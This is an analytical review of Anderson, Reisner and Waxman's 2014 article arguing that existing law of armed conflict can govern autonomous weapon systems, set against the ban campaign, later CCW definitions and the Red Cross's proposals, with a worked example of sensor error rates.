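# Anderson, Reisner and Waxman on Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapons (2014)

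## The article, its authors and the debate it entered

*Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), by Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman, is a 26-page article in *International Law Studies*, a journal of the US Naval War College. It is about weapons that can select and attack targets on their own once a person has switched them on. The authors argue that such weapons are not illegal as such and that the rules States already accept for war can govern them. They oppose both a treaty banning these weapons and a moratorium on their development. Instead, they want States to adapt the existing rules gradually, as the technology comes in, by checking new weapons for legality, publishing national policies and working out common standards. But they expect autonomous weapons to bring risks of their own and to strain the existing law in places.

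### The authors

Anderson teaches law at American University's Washington College of Law, and Waxman at Columbia Law School. By 2014 they had been writing about autonomous weapons together for two years, and they continued afterwards; Anderson (2017) thanks Waxman as a "frequent co-author" on the subject. Waxman had earlier worked at the State Department, the National Security Council and the Defense Department, where he was deputy assistant secretary for detainee affairs, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' profile *Matthew C. Waxman*. Human Rights Watch, whose call for a ban the article opposes, made Anderson head of its arms division in 1991, according to the Carnegie Council's profile *Kenneth Anderson*.

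Reisner was new to the partnership. He had spent 19 years in Israeli government service, including ten (1995 to 2004) as head of the Israeli military's International Law Department, and had negotiated and drafted texts in the peace talks with Jordan and the Palestinians, according to Herzog Fox & Neeman's profile *Daniel Reisner*. By 2014 he was a partner at that law firm, practising in defence and aerospace. He has since died; the American Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists mourned him in a letter of 15 July 2026, *In Memory of Adv. Daniel Reisner*.

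Anderson, Reisner and Waxman say in a footnote that they include former national security officials of the United States and Israel. They mention this to explain why they are cautious about what those two governments regard as binding law. Their background is also relevant because the working systems they name as examples, the Patriot and Phalanx anti-missile systems and Iron Dome, are American and Israeli, so both governments might have had something to lose from a ban.

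### Treaties, custom and the rules of attack

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, is the set of international rules on how the parties to a war may fight it. Some of these rules are in treaties, which bind only the States that have joined them. Others are customary and bind States generally, whether or not they have signed a treaty. A customary rule develops from state practice (what States actually do) when States follow the practice because they think the law requires it. A practice they follow for convenience or as a matter of policy does not count, however regular it is.

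The difference matters here because neither the United States nor Israel has joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions and sets out detailed rules on attacks. Only the parts of it that are also custom bind these two States. Anderson and colleagues treat the rule on proportionality as a customary rule that the Protocol wrote down. They are more guarded about precautions in attack. American and Israeli forces take strict precautions, they write, but neither government has formally stated in public whether it regards them as a customary duty. This affects their own proposal, because they hope that standards which militaries develop internally will one day become law. A treaty could make the standards law by writing them down, but for them to become custom, the States concerned would have to follow them and also show that they felt legally obliged to do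 so.

Targeting law is the rules on how an attacker may use a lawful weapon, three of which recur throughout the article. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions in attack requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians.

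A weapon is illegal per se if it is unlawful by its nature, whatever the circumstances of its use. Using a legal weapon can still be a crime, as when a soldier fires a rifle into a crowd of civilians. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman rely on this distinction in their main legal claim, that autonomy does not make a weapon illegal per se. They accept that an autonomous weapon could be unlawful to use on some battlefields, even many.

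### From the first essay to publication

Anderson and Waxman posted a draft of their first essay on the subject, *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), in April 2012, before it became a public controversy. They argued that lethal autonomous machines would inevitably reach the battlefield, but in small steps. Better sensors and computers would make them possible, while faster fighting and political pressure to protect soldiers and civilians would create the demand. In one example, a small armed robot scouts for snipers around a peacekeeping force. The first version alerts a person, who decides whether to shoot. The next shoots unless the person vetoes the attack. But an enemy can jam or hack the communications link, and one engineering solution is to cut the link and let the robot run on its own programming, which makes it autonomous even though nobody set out to build an autonomous weapon.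 Anderson and Waxman concluded that treaties banning such weapons would not work, and they urged the US government to shape international expectations before these settled on either a ban or no limits at all.

The debate started in November 2012 with two documents. On 19 November, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic released *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. On 21 November, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) described the Directive as the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) covers everything from design to use in the field, including guided munitions that can choose their own targets,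 but excludes cyber systems and unarmed drones. The department wanted to reduce the chance that failures in such weapons would lead to unintended attacks. It also required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, wrote that the debate between these two positions had something of "ships passing in the night". By their account, the department was dealing with research already under way, while Human Rights Watch was predicting what machines would never manage, however far the technology advanced. Anderson and Waxman had themselves criticised the report, but their account helps to explain why the 2014 article presents the Directive as an example of good national policy, with *Losing Humanity* as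 its main target. *Policy Review* published their first essay in December 2012. Wittes (2012), in *Readings*, a post of 3 December on the national security site Lawfare, mentions having already linked to the essay in a critique of the Human Rights Watch report.

The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, published Anderson and Waxman's second essay, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on 9 April 2013. A United Nations report by Christof Heyns, the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, bears the same date. Heyns proposed that States declare national moratoria on lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on a framework. Anderson and Waxman therefore argued only against a ban in the essay and did not address the proposed moratorium until the 2014 article.

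In February 2014 the Naval War College's International Law Department held an expert forum on autonomous weapons in Newport, Rhode Island, with the law school of Roger Williams University and West Point's Center for the Rule of Law. The article is one of the forum's papers. Anderson and Waxman (2014), in *Readings*, recalled that participants had a wide range of backgrounds and views. Michael Schmitt, however, already held a position close to the article's. He chaired the department when he and Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop*, took up the legal debate that the Human Rights Watch report had set off. They concluded that an autonomous weapon was very unlikely to be unlawful per se, and Anderson, Reisner and Waxman largely follow their analysis.

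Between the forum and publication, States took up the matter. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty under which States restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, and its parties held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. (Anderson and Waxman's 2017 chapter wrongly dates the start of these meetings to 2013.) A major theme was "meaningful human control", the proposed requirement that people keep a real say in each use of lethal force. Article 36, a British organisation, had argued for the idea in a memorandum to CCW delegates in November 2013. The authors had time to respond, since they last checked some of their web sources on 29 July. The Naval War College's Stockton Center for the Study of International Law then published the article in volume 90 of the journal. When Anderson and Waxman announced it on 17 September 2014, they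 chose to quote the passage rejecting meaningful human control as a first principle.

### What changed after the 2013 essay

The authors describe the article as an expansion of the Hoover essay, and parts of it are almost word for word the same, but the changes are considerable. In 2013 Anderson and Waxman mostly addressed Washington, urging the United States to resist its own tendency toward secrecy, explain the standards it applies to its weapons and bring its allies along. In 2014 they and Reisner advise States in general, as well as the arms industry. Reisner's joining may explain this change, though the authors give no reason for it.

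The biggest change from the 2013 essay concerns treaties. That essay presents the slow growth of national norms and best practices as "a better approach than treaties", using "norms" to mean widely held expectations, whether or not they are formally binding. In the 2014 article, the authors write that some form of international instrument "is probably needed eventually", so long as it largely codifies what States have already converged on. The earlier essay had not ruled out a treaty entirely, since part of its objection was to rushing into binding rules. The change is still a real step towards those who wanted new law, though the instrument they describe is far from the one campaigners were asking for.

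The legal analysis is also fuller. The essay has two tests for whether a weapon is illegal per se, and the article adds a third, on weapons whose harmful effects nobody can control. The article has about two pages on precautions in attack, which the essay mentions once in parentheses. The authors are also more careful about customary law. In 2013 Anderson and Waxman supposed that the United States "very likely accepts" as custom the parts of Additional Protocol I they were discussing, chiefly Article 36, on the legal review of new weapons. A year later the three authors say only that neither the United States nor Israel appears to have given an official view on each aspect of Article 36.

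The article gives less space to the moral objection to letting machines kill and to the question of who would answer for a machine's mistakes. Anderson and Waxman reply to both more fully in their 2013 essay, over several pages. In the article, the authors touch on accountability in a sentence with a footnote, and later add that the commander is responsible for an operation.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

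The authors took their definition from the Directive, which defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets ...". "Engage" here means attack. When the Defense Department revised the Directive in 2023, it kept this wording but dropped "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch 2023). The definition covers only what happens after activation, so a person may still have decided to switch the weapon on, and where.

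A highly automated system, by contrast, does most of the targeting itself but leaves a person the power to approve or stop an attack. Anderson and colleagues regard automation as a continuum of designs. One of their examples would fire by itself but need a person's permission whenever it expected collateral damage above a certain level. The borrowed wording does not separate the two classes cleanly. A missile-defence system that needs nobody's approval to fire can select and engage targets without further intervention, so on a literal reading it is autonomous, even if a person watching could stop it. Anderson and colleagues hedge on such systems, calling existing ones "autonomous (or at least very highly automated)". They think the border between the two classes is thin and unstable in practice, and they later use this as an argument against a ban.

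Landmines also need no operator once laid. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman accept that mines might fit the definition if "select" meant only "triggered", but they read it as "selection among" targets, which limits the article to technologically sophisticated weapons designed to choose. In their 2017 chapter, Anderson and Waxman repeat the point and add that some form of machine reasoning has to produce the targeting decision. This reading is sensible, since the debate was mainly about artificial intelligence. But the campaign against autonomous weapons modelled itself on the one behind the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which banned antipersonnel mines, and that precedent counts for less if mines are a different kind of weapon.

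### The questions and the answer

After setting out the definition, the authors ask whether and how autonomous weapon systems differ from other new weapons. They then ask whether States can and should regulate these systems, to the extent that they differ, within the existing law of armed conflict. If so, they ask how States should do it, and if not, what other approach would be appropriate.

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman argue that autonomous weapons have special features that create risks and make the existing law harder to apply, but that the law can adapt to them and an outright ban is misguided. They say States should instead regulate the weapons internationally, through an eventual common instrument; nationally, through each State's own rules and policies; and among the companies that build the weapons and the militaries that would use them.

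## Why the authors reject a ban

### Autonomy in small steps

Anderson and colleagues' case against a ban starts from the prediction that militaries will automate one function after another, both in the weapon and in the vehicle or aircraft that carries it. They illustrate this with a series of increasingly autonomous designs. The two least autonomous, taken from Anderson and Waxman's first essay, are a robot that alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire, and one that fires unless the operator vetoes the attack. A third design picks targets and fires on its own, but waits for permission whenever it predicts collateral damage above a set level. In the most autonomous design, the human role after activation is "vanishingly small".

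The third design has to recognise civilians and estimate the harm to them, and Anderson, Reisner and Waxman write that in 2014 research on this was still theoretical. A fully autonomous weapon that ignores civilians is much simpler to build, so the designs are not in order of difficulty. Anderson and Waxman had noted how much simpler such a weapon is in their 2013 essay, where they expected someone to sell a system for use in cities that shoots at whatever is firing and takes no account of bystanders. A State could therefore skip the third design, which seems to me a reason to want rules early, whether or not they include a ban.

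The article divides the pressures behind this development into demand and supply. On the demand side, besides the political pressure to protect soldiers and civilians, militaries want speed, because the faster system usually wins the engagement. Speed can also spare civilians, since there is less time between identification and attack for the target to move or for someone to walk into range. The authors' example is Libya in 2011, where NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow to hit mobile targets accurately in a city full of civilians, and the alliance asked the United States for surveillance drones and then armed ones. (People flew those drones remotely, so the example shows a demand for faster targeting more than for autonomy.)

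Private companies working on products such as self-driving cars and surgical robots are developing much of the robotics and AI that autonomous weapons would use. The authors think that people who have learned to trust a driverless car may one day demand, on moral grounds, that the same technology be used in war. A ban would have to keep weapons from using technology that will spread anyway.

In 2014 Anderson, Reisner and Waxman expected genuine autonomy to remain rare for the foreseeable future, and the systems they could cite were mostly used to defend against other machines where few civilians were present. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that about two years earlier a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in Ukraine, probably the first such deaths, and that a weapon of this kind killed three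 civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. This fits the authors' prediction that small technical advances would bring the weapons into places where civilians live, and it means that a ban agreed now would come after the weapons had begun to cause harm.

### Three grounds and four proposals

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman distinguish three grounds for a ban. Some critics doubt that machines will ever be good enough to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh civilian harm against military gain. Others hold that killing requires the judgment of a moral agent, someone who can answer for a wrong decision. A third group accepts that autonomous weapons may be lawful under existing rules but wants to stop them as a precaution, at least until States have agreed on a legal framework.

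*Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch's 2012 report, relied on the first two. Its initial evaluation was that fully autonomous weapons could not follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity. In their 2017 handbook chapter, Anderson and Waxman concede that this may prove true, but reply that research on autonomous decisions was only a couple of decades old and could not support a prediction about all future technology. The report also objected that robots lack compassion. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman answer in the 2014 article that robots also lack fear, anger and vengefulness, and that much of the law of armed conflict exists because of what these lead soldiers to do.

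The proposals differ in scope. Human Rights Watch wanted to ban the development, production and use of robotic weapons that can choose to use lethal force without human input or supervision, and wanted States to review components that could lead to them. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns against military robotics, called for a ban on developing, deploying and using "armed autonomous unmanned systems". The organisation Article 36 instead demanded meaningful human control. The national moratoria that Heyns proposed would cover testing and production as well as use.

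### The replies, one at a time

The authors first reply that none of these formulas contains a clear line. Even a ban on "lethal decision making" by machines, they write, leaves open whether a machine may attack a tank, which is an object but has a soldier inside.

I think they make too much of this. Vague standards are normal in the law they want to rely on. They say that nobody has a formula for when civilian harm is "excessive", yet they regard proportionality as a fundamental rule that armies can apply. Their own proposal also needs a line between autonomous weapons and others. The international instrument they have in mind might require every autonomous weapon to have a human override or a way of neutralising itself, or set a minimum standard for its sensors, and a State would have to know which weapons these duties covered. But a mistake about the line matters less under their scheme.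 A weapon wrongly classed as autonomous would get an extra safety feature, whereas under a ban the State would lose the weapon. And the core of their instrument would only confirm that existing law applies, which is true of every weapon, autonomous or not.

Their point about reprogramming is better. A fully autonomous system and one with a human override have basically the same architecture, so whoever can build one with an override can probably make it fully autonomous by changing the software. An outside observer could not tell them apart without knowing a lot about how the army uses them. This makes a ban hard to verify even if everyone agrees on the definition, and a State could keep its weapons formally supervised until it needed them to be fully autonomous.

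A related worry is that human supervision may be only nominal. Whether a person with a veto really controls the weapon depends on staffing, training and how much time the fighting leaves. In 2013 Anderson and Waxman listed among the dangers of these weapons the mistaken belief that an operator can keep up with the machine. But this does not clearly weaken the campaigners' case, because *Losing Humanity* already counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person could in principle override it but supervision was too limited to matter in practice. If nominal supervision is the danger, a rule about the quality of control addresses it more directly than a rule about the machine. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman answer that such a rule would be hard to enforce. That is true, but their own proposed guidance on what commanders must know before using these weapons would be about as hard to check from outside.

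Another reason is the advantage a ban would give to States that stay out of it, or join it and cheat. The 2013 essay argues more fully that the States most likely to build such weapons are the least likely to accept limits, and that the civilian uses of the technology make cheating easier. This objection applies to almost any arms treaty, and the same essay concedes that the ban on poison gas survived the twentieth century with considerable success. States that would ignore a ban would presumably ignore shared standards too, but a State that follows the authors' standards keeps its autonomous weapons, so it risks less when a rival breaks the rules.

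Lastly, a ban could lead to more deaths if autonomous weapons turned out to be more accurate than soldiers and less prone to panic. The 2013 essay adds that if a ban also stopped research, future generations would never find out what they had lost. This possible loss is worth considering, but in 2014 it was as speculative as the harms a ban was meant to prevent, since weapons that could weigh civilian harm did not exist. It is also a weaker objection to a moratorium, which would only postpone the benefits. The authors' main reply to Heyns is that there is no legal gap to justify waiting, because the law of armed conflict and weapons reviews already apply. They could have made the stronger argument that a moratorium on testing would cut off the experience with real systems from which they want common rules to develop.

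Another argument for a ban is that if autonomous weapons make war less deadly, leaders may start wars more readily. The article mentions this risk and notes that remotely piloted drones raise the same issue. Anderson and Waxman had answered the argument in 2013, saying that denying soldiers and civilians an available protection in order to restrain politicians amounts to holding those soldiers and civilians hostage. I find this persuasive about a single war, but it does not show that total harm would fall even if there were more wars.

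### The blinding-laser precedent

In October 1995 States adopted a protocol to the CCW banning blinding laser weapons. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman call it the leading example of a ban on an advanced weapon that nobody had yet deployed. It is the obvious precedent for their opponents, but they mention it only in a footnote, to show that a weapon's legality depends on the use its designers intended. The protocol covers lasers "specifically designed", as their only combat function or one of several, to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision.

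The wording is relevant to the line-drawing objection because a laser built for some other purpose may also be able to blind people. The technology therefore separates banned lasers from permitted ones no more neatly than software separates supervised weapons from autonomous ones. The negotiators based the ban on what a laser was designed to do and accepted that it would not cover every laser capable of blinding.

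There are good replies to the comparison with blinding lasers, though the authors do not make them in the article. The laser ban covers one particular injury and left armies other ways to fight, whereas autonomy can be used in almost any weapon and brings the speed that the authors think wins engagements. The United States probably gave up little by accepting the laser ban, since Defense Department lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s, according to the 2013 essay. That essay also describes how prohibitions on submarines and military aircraft eroded because the weapons were too useful. If usefulness decides which bans survive, a general ban on autonomous weapons has poor prospects, and the authors would have done better to lead with this argument than with definitions.

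### The definition of September 2026

In 2013 Anderson and Waxman predicted that States would be unable to agree on what counts as a prohibited autonomous weapon. For a long time they looked right. In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) listed the definition among the main disputes in the CCW's group of governmental experts and thought the group might well fail to reach consensus. As late as July 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026) still described a debate in which no one could agree on what the term meant.

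On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report by consensus. Paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and other technology "operating together" that are jointly "capable" of identifying, selecting and fatally attacking a target without an operator intervening.

Read literally, this definition classifies most of the robots on the authors' ladder. It excludes the robot that only alerts an operator. It covers the one that fires unless someone vetoes the attack and the one that asks permission only above a certain level of expected harm, because both are capable of killing without intervention. The word "capable" avoids much of the problem of nominal supervision, since nobody has to measure how attentive the supervisor is. It helps less with reprogramming, because the definition does not settle whether the alerting robot is already capable of firing by itself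 if it needs only a software update to do so.

Aurel Sari, in the EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), criticises the same word for a different reason, though he is writing about the States' text, not the 2014 article. An earlier draft of that text required "functionally integrated" components, which Sari reads as excluding equipment that helps a weapon without being necessary to it, such as a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The chair of the group said the new phrase, "operating together", means the same, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, so the combination that makes up the weapon system can change from one attack to the next. If being capable of contributing is enough, a sensor that may never take part in an attack could count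 as part of a weapon and need a legal review.

The definition may also be too narrow. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that the group's draft text would not cover AI systems that only advise on targets, such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The adopted wording seems to leave them out too, as long as a person orders each strike. If that person approves the machine's suggestions in seconds, the human role is about as nominal as the one the authors described, but the weapon still does not count as autonomous under the definition. States may also have agreed on the words without agreeing on their meaning. The Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* had found that States understood "intervention" and "lethality" differently, and both ideas are in paragraph 25.

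The line-drawing objection no longer holds in its strong form, that States could not agree on a definition. All of them, including those that oppose a ban, have accepted common wording. But the text they accepted it for leaves open whether any treaty will follow, and governments may argue harder over a definition that determines which weapons they have to give up. Checking what a weapon's software allows is as difficult as it was in 2014.

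The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed a different line, which avoids some of these problems. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft of paragraph 25 workable, but asked States to add a ban on systems that are triggered by people or whose target profile represents people. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The ICRC was not replying to Anderson and his co-authors, but under its proposal a machine could attack the tank they ask about, because the target profile is a vehicle. The proposal would also allow most of the uses for which the authors make their best case, such as missile defence and combat at sea. It would rule out armed robots that hunt for snipers, and with them any protection such robots might one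 day offer.

### Human or machine

Many of these replies do not apply to Article 36's proposal, because it does not require a ban on any class of machine. The authors reject the proposal on principle. In their view, the aim of the law is to reduce the harm of war by whatever lawful means work best, and it should not matter whether the shooter is "a 'who' or a 'what'". They argue that debate should start with no preference for either humans or machines. They add that the principle of humanity in the law of armed conflict is about protecting people and does not require people to operate the weapons.

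In their 2017 chapter, Anderson and Waxman develop the case against a ban by criticizing the demand for "meaningful human control." They object first that the phrase is popular because it is vague. The United States could say that its weapons have the proper amount of control, campaigners could say that no truly autonomous weapon ever does, and other governments could sign up while secretly building what they liked. Anderson and Waxman also argue that the core principles of the law of armed conflict, such as distinction and proportionality, limit the effects of fighting, while a requirement of human control restricts the means of fighting, whatever the effects. The rule would therefore forbid a machine from acting on its own even in situations where that would do less harm.

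Later events support the warning about vagueness. Russia and Austria had both just accepted a text that requires human judgement and control when they took different positions at a preparatory meeting, the week after the experts adopted their report. Russia called human control an important element in complying with the law, but said that States should decide its forms for themselves, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria said that humans must always remain in control and warned against leaving the matter to a multitude of national approaches.

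Neutrality between humans and machines is harder to defend, partly because the authors do not keep to it. They present the US Directive, which requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", as a step in the right direction. They ask whether every autonomous weapon should have a human override, which would clearly favor the human. Their legal argument also relies on commanders to judge, before they launch a weapon, whether it suits the place and the target. By 2017 Anderson and Waxman were writing that the debate was really about how to regulate the interaction between machines and people, which is close to what the more moderate supporters of human control want to discuss.

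The moral objection is that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however well it aims. Anderson and Waxman credit the ethicist Wendell Wallach with the fullest version, which holds that only a being with a conscience can rightly make that choice. They find the argument difficult to answer because it rests on a principle that people either accept or don't. They replied in 2017 that a machine's decision to kill may diminish the dignity of the person killed, but that dignity has to give way at some point if the machine kills fewer people and does less damage. They expect driverless cars to change how people feel about the objection.

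I doubt that the comparison with cars helps much. A passenger accepts a small risk of an accident in return for a safer journey, whereas the weapon is meant to kill its target, who has agreed to nothing. The concession about dignity matters more. If killing by machine is morally worse in itself, a human should make the decision whenever the two would do equally well, and the machine should replace the human only if it is better by some margin. This weak initial preference for the human, which evidence could overcome, is more reasonable than the article's strict neutrality.

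The Red Cross gives practical reasons for its position as well as moral ones. It states the moral case in the title of a 2026 post on its law blog, *Machines should not make life and death decisions*. In the August working paper, it argues that it is hard to picture a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawfully killing civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that such weapons could spread to police forces and criminals. These are claims about effects, so the authors' neutrality does not answer them. The authors would have to show that the machines can recognise a surrender, or that armies would use them only where nobody is likely to surrender.

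Accountability is the other main objection. A court cannot punish a computer, and the people involved all have excuses, since the soldier did not understand the program, the programmer was not fighting a war, and the planner could not foresee what the machine would do. Anderson and Waxman set out this problem fairly in 2017 but deny that it should decide the matter. They argue that criminal trials of individuals are only one way to enforce the law, and that the law has its greatest effect when it binds a whole side in a war, through that side's rules of engagement and through sanctions for breaking them. They would not give up a real reduction in deaths to preserve individual criminal liability.

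This works if the machines reduce deaths and outside pressure on the State is effective. If neither is true, the victims get less protection and no trial. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, writing about the law in general and not the article, argues after the Ukrainian cases that existing law is built around human decisions and does not cover killings in which no human chose the target. The authors would answer that the commander who launched the drone is responsible. That is a good answer if he knew or should have known what the drone would do, but a poor one if he had reasonable grounds to trust it and it still killed the wrong people.

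## How existing law would judge and review an autonomous weapon

Whether a commander had good reason to trust an autonomous weapon depends on what lawyers and engineers checked before he received it and on where he used it. The law of armed conflict separately requires that the weapon not be illegal per se and that soldiers follow targeting law each time they use it. Schmitt and Thurnher, the 2014 article's main legal source, accuse Human Rights Watch of confusing these requirements when it concluded that robots could not obey the rule of distinction. A robot that cannot obey that rule in a city may still have lawful uses elsewhere.

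### Is the weapon itself illegal?

Three rules can make a weapon illegal per se. One forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning nobody can aim them at a military target even when using them as intended. Schmitt and Thurnher's example is the Scud missile, which Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War. It was too inaccurate to hit a particular target in a city, so firing it at cities was unlawful. But it could hit troops in open desert or a very large base without seriously endangering civilians, so the missile itself was legal. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian is not illegal per se if its makers intend it for places without civilians.

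Anderson and colleagues adopt this reasoning but omit an important qualification. Schmitt and Thurnher write that an anti-personnel weapon intended for cities is illegal per se unless it can tell civilians from combatants. A weapon meant for empty areas must be able to stay inside them, through limited range or programming, and arguably must stop after a set time, because few places stay empty permanently. So the rule excludes some autonomous weapons, but a robot that fails it as an urban weapon could still pass as a desert one. The result depends heavily on the intended use, which the State acquiring the weapon gets to describe.

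Another rule forbids weapons that cause combatants suffering with no military purpose, such as shells filled with glass splinters that X-rays cannot detect. Whether the weapon is autonomous makes no difference, because the rule concerns what the munition does to the body, not how the target was chosen.

The remaining rule covers weapons whose harmful effects nobody can control. The standard example is a biological weapon, since an attacker may infect the right soldiers and still be unable to stop the disease from spreading. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman cite Schmitt and Thurnher for this rule, and explain in the same footnote that it concerns uncontrolled effects rather than uncontrolled weapons. This is their response to critics who might object that a weapon running on probabilistic software is uncontrolled because some of its decisions can't be predicted.

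This answer is weaker for robots than for germs. The people and objects hit by a weapon that chooses its own targets are surely among its effects, and Additional Protocol I refers to effects that an attacker "cannot" limit as the Protocol requires. If no commander could keep a robot's fire on military targets, the robot would be illegal under this rule or the one on indiscriminate weapons. The footnote rebuts only the broader claim that any unpredictability makes a weapon illegal.

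### One weapon in four places

Suppose a navy, an air force and an army buy the same targeting system, which recognises military craft and vehicles and fires on them without human approval. The system is invented, but the four settings below come from the article.

Defending a ship against missiles is the easiest case. An incoming missile is clearly a military object, and the Phalanx system already identifies missiles by their speed and altitude. Far from shipping lanes and air routes, there are no civilians to weigh against the military advantage. Elsewhere, the commander would have to check the traffic before letting the system fire on its own. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner they mistook for an attacker, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. Schmitt and Thurnher use the incident to show that human judgment can be worse than the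 machine's data. The incident also shows that civilians may be present even when a ship is defending itself.

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman imagine aircraft over the open ocean that are so fast that only software can fly them and fire their weapons. Civilians are unlikely there, so a system with little ability to tell aircraft apart could be lawful. But if airliners might pass, the attacker must use any sensors that could identify them. Schmitt and Thurnher say that launching the weapon with those sensors switched off would clearly be unlawful.

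An empty desert raises few problems about civilians either, though the rule on precautions would require the attacker to send a reconnaissance drone first if it could safely narrow down the enemy's position. But distinction also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, as a tank's crew might be. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman do not discuss these soldiers in their legal analysis. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review* that supports the general position, replies that the law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender. Machines can recognise the usual gestures, such as raised hands. As for the wounded, the law judges attackers by what they could reasonably know, so it demands less of a pilot overhead than of an infantryman in the same trench as a wounded soldier. An army could therefore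 owe the wounded less by choosing a weapon with poorer sensors. Wood answers that poor sensors also reduce the number of places where commanders may use the weapon.

All three rules become hard to apply in a city. *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller's general defence of autonomous weapons, illustrates distinction with a parked civilian truck. An attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle and not a gun emplacement, a truck and not a tank, civilian and not military, and loaded with building supplies rather than ammunition. Soldiers make such mistakes too. American forces lost 35 Bradley fighting vehicles and Abrams tanks in the 1991 Gulf War, 27 of them to friendly fire. Trabucco and Heller conclude that whether machines or soldiers distinguish better is an empirical question, and that nobody has compared them systematically. That is fair, but the soldiers' record is not evidence of how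 well a machine would do.

Proportionality is even harder to judge. American forces already use software to estimate how many civilians a strike may harm, and Schmitt and Thurnher think a weapon could make similar estimates. Military advantage is harder to estimate because it changes during a war. A strike that destroys a headquarters and kills five civilians gains more early in a war than when the enemy is nearly beaten. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that people could set limits in advance, such as one civilian death for each tank destroyed in intense fighting, and adjust them before launch. Anderson and colleagues are more cautious and regard it as an open question whether anyone will build a machine that can apply the proportionality rule in a city.

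For now, both articles leave the judgment to the people who launch the weapon, which works if they can foresee what it will encounter. Schmitt and Thurnher concede that the longer a weapon operates after its last human input, the less reasonable the decision to launch it generally becomes, because life in the area may have changed.

Some lawyers deny that a person has to make these judgments. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the Protocol's rules on precautions prescribe an analysis without saying that a human must perform it. He quotes the Red Cross's opposing view that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make the judgments themselves. He also argues that States did not agree on any such requirement. This point is weaker now than it was in 2020, because the experts' report of September 2026 calls for human judgement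 and control, though the report is not a treaty.

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman think the rule on precautions may be the hardest of the three for a machine working alone among civilians to follow. They place the duty mainly on the commanders who plan the whole operation, because a soldier or weapon carrying out one part rarely has full information. The weapon itself would probably still need to be able to break off an attack. Commanders must also choose the means that will harm civilians least without giving up military advantage, which can count for or against using an autonomous weapon.

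Wood gives an example that favours using an autonomous weapon. An enemy headquarters has five to ten civilians inside, and its military value would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small autonomous drone recognises uniforms well but may mistake a mop for a rifle, so its user expects it to shoot three to five civilians. Wood concludes that the user must choose the drone. He rejects the objection that the drone would be targeting civilians. He argues that the commander is attacking the headquarters, and that a machine cannot attack anyone because it only executes a process.

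This argument is persuasive when the target is a single building. But if a commander could treat a whole district as the target, any number of mistaken shootings would count as incidental harm by the same reasoning, and the rule of distinction would add little to the rule of proportionality. Wood also assumes the user knows how often the drone makes mistakes.

### An invented example with numbers

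The same error rate can lead to very different results, so knowing a weapon's error rate is not enough. Suppose a sensor finds 95% of the military vehicles in an area and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones. If ten military vehicles are present, it flags 9.5 of them on average. These figures are invented.

| Civilian vehicles present | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
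| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 100 | 9.5 | 1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

The sensor is equally good in every row. With ten civilian vehicles around, nearly every flag is right, but with a thousand, slightly more than half are wrong. To make 99% of flags right again in the last case, engineers would have to cut the rate of false flags from one in a hundred to about one in ten thousand.

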